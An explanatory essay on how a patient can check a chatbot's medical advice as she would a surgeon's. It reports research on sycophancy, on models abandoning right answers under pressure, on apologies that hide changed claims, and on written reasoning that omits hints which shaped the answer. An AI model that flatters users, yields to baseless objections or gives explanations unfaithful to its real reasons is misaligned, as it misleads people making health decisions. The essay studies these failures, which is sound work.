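Checking takes time even when it improves the result. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial of 50 doctors, in which access to a language model did not significantly change their diagnostic scores (76% with it, 74% without) or their speed. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doubting it may sometimes have made the doctors' answers worse.

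A remedy can also make people more selective and still leave them with fewer right answers. Suppose a warning makes Joan more cautious in the 40 disagreements from the earlier example. She now keeps her own answer in six of the ten cases where the AI is wrong, up from four, but switches to the AI's answer in only 21 of the 30 where it is right, down from 24. She is more selective, since her two rates add up to 130% instead of 120%, but she ends up with 27 right answers instead of 28 because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

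With the warning, she follows two fewer pieces of wrong advice but rejects three more pieces of right advice. The warning is still worth having if following a piece of wrong advice does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a piece of right advice. That could easily be true if the AI recommends an irreversible operation, but probably not if it suggests a harmless exercise.

The same reasoning applies to people who use AI at work, where some checks take much more effort than others. A programmer can often run code in seconds to see whether it does what she wanted, though this won't reveal every fault. A lawyer has to open each case that an AI cites and read enough of it to know whether it supports the argument. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about effort, the lawyer will be more tempted than the programmer to skip the check, even if a mistake would have worse consequences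 for her.

Some companies now let AI systems carry out several steps of a task by themselves. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that a mistake in one step can then affect later steps. A person who checks only the finished work may have to trace the mistake back through all of them, so checking the AI's plan before it starts can be less work.

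## Where do the habits of a careful patient fail with AI assistants?

Joan can check her surgeon in several ways before she lets him operate. She can try the same checks on a chatbot that gives her advice, but some are easier and others stop working.

| Check | With a surgeon | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A regulator licenses him and can stop him practising | No medical regulator licenses it |
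| Record | His past patients | Tests of one version, which the company may have replaced |
| Interests | His hospital earns a fee if she has surgery | The company gains if she keeps using the chatbot |
| Reasons | He can explain what led him to his view | The explanation may leave out what produced the answer |
| Objections | Awkward to raise | Easy to raise, but it may give way to bad ones |
| Another opinion | Takes weeks, and is partly independent | Takes seconds, but other models often make the same mistakes |
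| Results | He may see her again after the operation | It has no way of knowing unless she reports back |

### Who is giving the advice?

Chatbots have no equivalent of the surgeon's licence. A good score in a medical exam is a poor substitute, as the Oxford experiment showed.

A chatbot's record is also harder to use. A surgeon who was careful last year is probably careful this year, but a company can change a chatbot overnight and keep the name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it had made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable. Someone who had read a good review of ChatGPT the week before would have had no warning. But researchers can put thousands of identical questions to one version of a chatbot, which nobody could do with a surgeon. If Joan can find results for the version she is using, she may learn more from them than from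 the surgeon's record.

The company behind a chatbot has its own interests. It earns nothing if Joan has surgery, so the chatbot is a reasonable check on a surgeon who might be too keen to operate. But the company wants her to come back, and people like advisers who agree with them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users to please them. Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to the human ratings that companies use in training, because people sometimes rate an agreeable answer above an accurate one. So Joan should be most careful when a chatbot tells her what she hoped to hear.

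### What the law requires

A Californian law that took effect in January 2026, Assembly Bill 489, forbids companies to let an AI system use titles or phrases implying that a licensed person is giving the advice. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned companies from offering therapy through AI, though licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as paperwork. The Californian law doesn't protect Joan from bad advice about her knee if it comes from a chatbot that doesn't present itself as a doctor.

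Rules on medical devices could fill this gap, but whether they apply depends on what the maker intends the product to do. The US Food and Drug Administration treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. Britain's medicines regulator wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to count as a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. So even though many people use chatbots for diagnosis, a company can often avoid these rules by saying that its chatbot isn't meant for that, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT Health.

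If advice from a chatbot injures Joan, it isn't clear who has to compensate her. An EU directive that applies to products sold from December 2026 treats software as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove that the company was negligent, only that the software was defective and caused the injury. Courts have yet to settle whether a wrong answer is a defect. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A court might treat a chatbot differently, since a chatbot's answer is written for one person.

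Liability matters even to people who never sue, because it gives whoever is liable a reason to prevent mistakes. Few injured patients sue their doctors, but surgeons still know they could lose a case. A company that is unlikely to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has less reason to prevent them, although it may still worry about its reputation.

### Do the stated reasons explain the answer?

When the surgeon explains his diagnosis, Joan learns something about how he reached it. A chatbot will also give reasons when she asks, but they may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

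Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the questions they gave to language models, for instance by including examples in which the right answer was always option A. The bias lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the bias, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

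Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They added hints about the answer to the questions and looked for cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may do better, but a user can't tell from the text whether anything is missing.

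People also misreport their reasons. The surgeon may sincerely point to the scan when his fee has influenced him too. Joan can deal with both problems by treating a stated reason as a claim to check. If the chatbot recommends exercises because trials found them as good as surgery, she can check whether the trials found this, whatever led to the answer. But she shouldn't conclude from a carefully written answer that the chatbot has considered her case carefully.

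### Does it give way to the right objections?

Joan could also object to an answer and see whether the chatbot changes it. This is useful only if the chatbot is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose it answers 800 out of 1,000 questions correctly, and Joan objects to every answer.

| How the chatbot responds | Right answers it gives up | Wrong answers it gives up | Accuracy of the answers it keeps |
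|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way 46% of the time, right or wrong | 368 of 800 | 92 of 200 | 80% |
| Gives up 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones | 80 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 92% |

In the first row, Joan learns nothing from the chatbot's response, because the answers it keeps are no more accurate than the ones it gives up. The 46% figure comes from an experiment by Laban and colleagues, which Alnasser and colleagues cite. Models reversed about that share of their answers when someone simply asked whether they were sure, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. These models gave up too many right answers for the question to be a useful test.

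More recent models seem firmer. Alnasser and colleagues put 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They then challenged each answer with prepared objections ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another language model sorted the 32,340 replies into four groups.

| What happened to the original claim | Share of replies |
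|---|---|
| Kept | 65.0% |
| Softened | 18.4% |
| Dropped | 15.1% |
| Replaced with a different claim | 1.5% |

The tone of the replies was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had kept its claim. About 85% of replies praised the user, apologised or otherwise sided with the user, and only 2.3% openly pushed back. About a third contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim anyway. In every 1,000 replies, roughly 192 apologised but kept the claim, and 215 changed or dropped it without apologising. If Joan objects and the chatbot apologises, she should reread the answer to see whether it has changed.

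These results don't show whether the models can tell a good objection from a bad one. Alnasser and colleagues used the same objections whether or not an answer was right, and they estimate that about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right, so nearly every objection to those answers was bad. A model that kept all its answers would have looked excellent, but it might also keep wrong answers when the objections were sound. To find out, researchers would need to give the models sound objections to wrong answers as well.

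Whether a model kept its advice also depended on the kind of objection. Models kept their advice 9.4 percentage points more often than average when the objection attacked the evidence for it, and 6.7 points less often when the objection was that the model wasn't qualified to advise. The second objection applies equally to everything a chatbot says about health, so it is no reason to abandon one piece of advice and not another.

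When users objected to health advice, 57% of replies referred them to an outside authority, often a doctor. This is sensible for someone with chest pain, but it helps Joan less if she is using the chatbot to check her surgeon's advice, because it sends her back to the surgeon.

Models differed widely, and the more capable ones were not consistently firmer. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Each conversation contained only one objection, but Alnasser and colleagues cite other research in which models became more sycophantic as the pressure continued. If Joan repeats an objection five times and the chatbot finally agrees, its agreement is probably due more to her persistence than to the facts about her knee.

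### How often do models make the same mistake?

Joan can put her question to a second chatbot in a minute, which is the quickest way for her to get a second opinion. But if the two chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, like the agreement of a second surgeon who copies the first.

When two AI models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so asking a second model may not expose the first one's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models answering harder questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about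 13% by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors, so Joan should at least choose a chatbot from a different company. But Kim and colleagues also found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

A comparison with random guessing may exaggerate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are tempting, and two doctors who had never met might choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it uses the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are, then measures how far the pair's agreement exceeds what that would predict. This can show which models are unusually similar, but not whether models in general are more alike than doctors, because the baseline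 also comes from models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does make a comparison with people. It looked at how GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula shows how much this matters to someone who averages several opinions:

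number of independent opinions they are worth = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of advisers and r is the correlation between their errors, assuming that they are all equally accurate.

| Three advisers | Correlation between errors | Worth this many independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 3.0 |
| Typical human forecasters | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| The three models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

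Consulting all three models is therefore only slightly better than consulting one. The human figure comes from earlier research in which people answered different questions, so the true gap may be larger or smaller. Forecasts also differ from medical advice, because an unforeseeable event makes all forecasters wrong at once.

Taking a vote among more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of the gap may be due to weaker models, whose votes counted as much as the best model's. A user wouldn't know in advance which model was best.

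At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote often missed the right answer. So Joan should pay more attention when chatbots disagree than when they agree. If two of them recommend exercises, she learns little from the second. If one recommends exercises and the other surgery, at least one answer is wrong for her knee or depends on an assumption the other doesn't make. She can ask each chatbot what its answer depends on.

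A second chatbot may miss errors in the first one's answer because it may make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was sometimes stronger when both models came from the same company.

### Who learns whether the advice worked?

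Joan can still test a chatbot's advice for herself, for example by trying an exercise for a month, but her result is unlikely to help anyone else. If she is still limping when the surgeon sees her again in the spring, he can learn from it. A chatbot doesn't schedule a follow-up, and even if she goes back and reports that the exercise made her knee worse, the model itself usually stays the same until the company trains a new version, which may or may not use her conversation. Nobody has counted how many people with torn cartilage got better after following the chatbot's advice, so another patient can't look that up.

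An AI company could track how its advice turns out better than any hospital could, by asking millions of users a month later what had happened to them. It would have to allow for the people who didn't reply and for the many knee problems that get better without treatment.

Patients have also traditionally checked advice with relatives and neighbours. This check is less useful if those people have all asked the same chatbot, or different ones that make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Each employer used a language model to rank applicants for a job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using models chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors. But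 a patient with an unusual illness could similarly hear from everyone she asks that it is nothing to worry about.

### What becomes easier

Some of the hardest parts of checking a doctor are easy with a chatbot. Joan can tell it that it is wrong without the fears that keep many patients quiet in the consulting room. She can also ask it to explain a word four times and still have time to raise her own concerns.

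Joan can ask for sources too, and she will often need to. Of the replies that Alnasser and colleagues studied, 56% supported the answer with reasoning and only 12% named a source. Those models couldn't search the web, so chatbots that can may name sources more often. The surgeon might tire of Joan asking for the trial behind every sentence, but a chatbot will at least try to provide it, and she can then read the trial herself.

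However, although Joan can easily object to a chatbot, she may learn less from its response than from the surgeon's. The surgeon has a professional reputation and probably doesn't enjoy admitting mistakes, so if he changes his mind after Joan mentions the exercises, her point was probably a good one. A chatbot has no reputation to protect in the conversation, and its training may have rewarded agreement. Joan can use the chatbot to practise her objection and find the evidence for it, then raise it with the surgeon.

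### Can a chatbot be an authority at all?

Joan's habits are based on the assumption that she is dealing with someone who knows more than she does. Some philosophers argue that knowledge requires beliefs, that language models have none, and that a chatbot therefore knows nothing and can't be an epistemic authority.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald disagrees with the conclusion. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), he points out that people's relationships with language models resemble their relationships with human authorities. As Alnasser and colleagues summarise his view, the user knows less than the system, can't follow how it works and defers to it, much as a patient defers to a doctor. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) sets out the three responses that Hauswald considers: deny that language models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs,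 or redefine authority so that it doesn't require beliefs.

Hauswald changes the definition. On his account, Joan defers to a language model when she treats its output as a sign that something is true, and the sign is strong enough for her to believe it. The output is a suitable sign if it is reliably connected to the truth. Joan therefore needs to know how often the chatbot is right about questions like hers, not whether it believes that exercises would help.

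The first of Mizrahi's two objections is that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Mizrahi argues that such output doesn't deserve the respect we give to authorities. In the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. This is a good question, because a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and Joan can still learn from it that she has a fever. If she knew nothing else about a language model, its indifference to truth would be a reason to expect errors, but it can't outweigh good evidence that the model is usually right.

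His second objection is that a language model can't take responsibility for what it says. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) similarly argues that a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. If the surgeon uses AI to read Joan's scan and then signs the report, he has accepted responsibility for it, and she can ask him about it. When she asks a chatbot at home, there may be nobody who has accepted responsibility for the answer.

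This goes too far as a claim about belief. If a chatbot had been right about 10,000 knees in a row, Joan would have an excellent reason to believe it about hers, even if the company denied all responsibility. But its reliability may be much harder to establish if nobody has to answer for its mistakes, because someone who does will usually look for them and correct them.

Other philosophers separate expertise from authority. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can't have genuine expertise. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they allow AI at most weak authority in certain contexts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori defend the comparison between AI and experts against criticism by the philosopher Boisseau. They say the comparison was meant only to show that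 AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that redefining authority helps anyone decide when to rely on AI. He suggests treating an AI system as if it were a human adviser to answer a particular question, while noting where the two differ. Joan can usefully think of a chatbot as another surgeon when she is deciding how much weight to give its agreement, but not when she wants to know who will see her at the follow-up appointment.

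### Four reasons to withhold deference

If some AI systems are authorities, the old dispute about preemption applies to them too. Should their word replace Joan's own reasons or count alongside them? Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that it should count alongside them, even when the system is more reliable than the user.

He thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for people, though he accepts that preemption is tempting here because an AI system doesn't get tired and, in some narrow fields, makes fewer mistakes than specialists. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It also doesn't hesitate or look unsure when a question is beyond its abilities. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasoning to follow it has no other reasoning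 to rely on.

Lange says that a user should defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference on any of four grounds:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system. For example, Joan might ask about her knee and get an answer from a system that has only been tested on chest scans.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error, such as underrating emergencies.
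- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered, such as an allergy she hasn't mentioned.

This rule is closer to preemption than his argument suggests. If none of the four grounds applies, the user defers. Grundmann's version of preemption makes similar exceptions, so Joan would do nearly the same things under either rule. They differ more on what she should believe when she and the system independently agree, because Lange would let her own reasons add to her confidence.

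Lange claims that his view would help doctors and other specialists keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for the four grounds. It would give them a reason to stay alert, but they might not manage it, because people find it hard to keep looking for errors they hardly ever find.

He also accepts that few current systems are authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four grounds applies. He thinks some narrow systems for reading medical images come close. By this standard, a general chatbot probably isn't an authority on Joan's knee, and she should treat its answer as one piece of evidence among several.

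### Should a more accurate system be overruled less often?

One objection to Lange is that his four grounds will do more harm as AI improves. If a system is right 99% of the time, people who overrule it will usually be wrong.

The reply is correct about ordinary disagreement. Suppose Joan is right about 60% of yes-or-no medical questions, and her errors are independent of the system's.

| The system is right | When they disagree, the system is right |
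|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 73% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 86% of the time |
| 99% of the time | 98.5% of the time |

Someone who weighs the evidence properly would therefore overrule a better system less often, without having to adopt preemption. Lange can accept this, because none of his grounds is the user's mere disagreement.

But 99% is an average, and a reason not to defer to an answer is a reason to think this case isn't average. Suppose 10,000 people ask a system whether a painkiller is safe for them, and it is right 9,900 times. A hundred of the 10,000 have kidney disease and haven't mentioned it, and the system is wrong about 70 of them.

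| | Number of people | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmentioned kidney disease | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 9,870 | 30 |

If you have kidney disease and didn't mention it, the system has only a 30% chance of being right about you, however good its average is. You should tell it about your kidneys and ask again, or ask a pharmacist. Suppose the company then releases a version that asks everyone about kidney disease and is wrong about only two of the hundred. You no longer have a reason not to defer to it, because it now has the information it was missing. So greater accuracy should change what you do if the system has improved on cases like yours.

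Suppose Joan has weaker grounds for doubt, having read that the system makes mistakes about knees, and this warning applies to 500 of the 10,000 answers, including 40 of the 100 wrong ones. People who rejected all 500 would replace 460 right answers to correct 40 wrong ones. If they asked a doctor about each answer instead, they would find the 40 errors, but each would take 12 or 13 consultations to find. If a later version made a tenth as many mistakes, each would take 125. The warning would still be true, but acting on it would be worthwhile only if an error could do serious harm.

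The third ground changes in another way as AI improves. Suppose the system becomes more accurate than any surgeon at reading a description of a knee. Joan's surgeon would no longer be comparably reliable, so his disagreement alone wouldn't be a reason not to defer to the system. But he has bent her leg and felt where it is swollen, which gives him evidence the system lacks. His disagreement would therefore count under the fourth ground, and Joan could start by giving the system his findings to see whether its answer changes.
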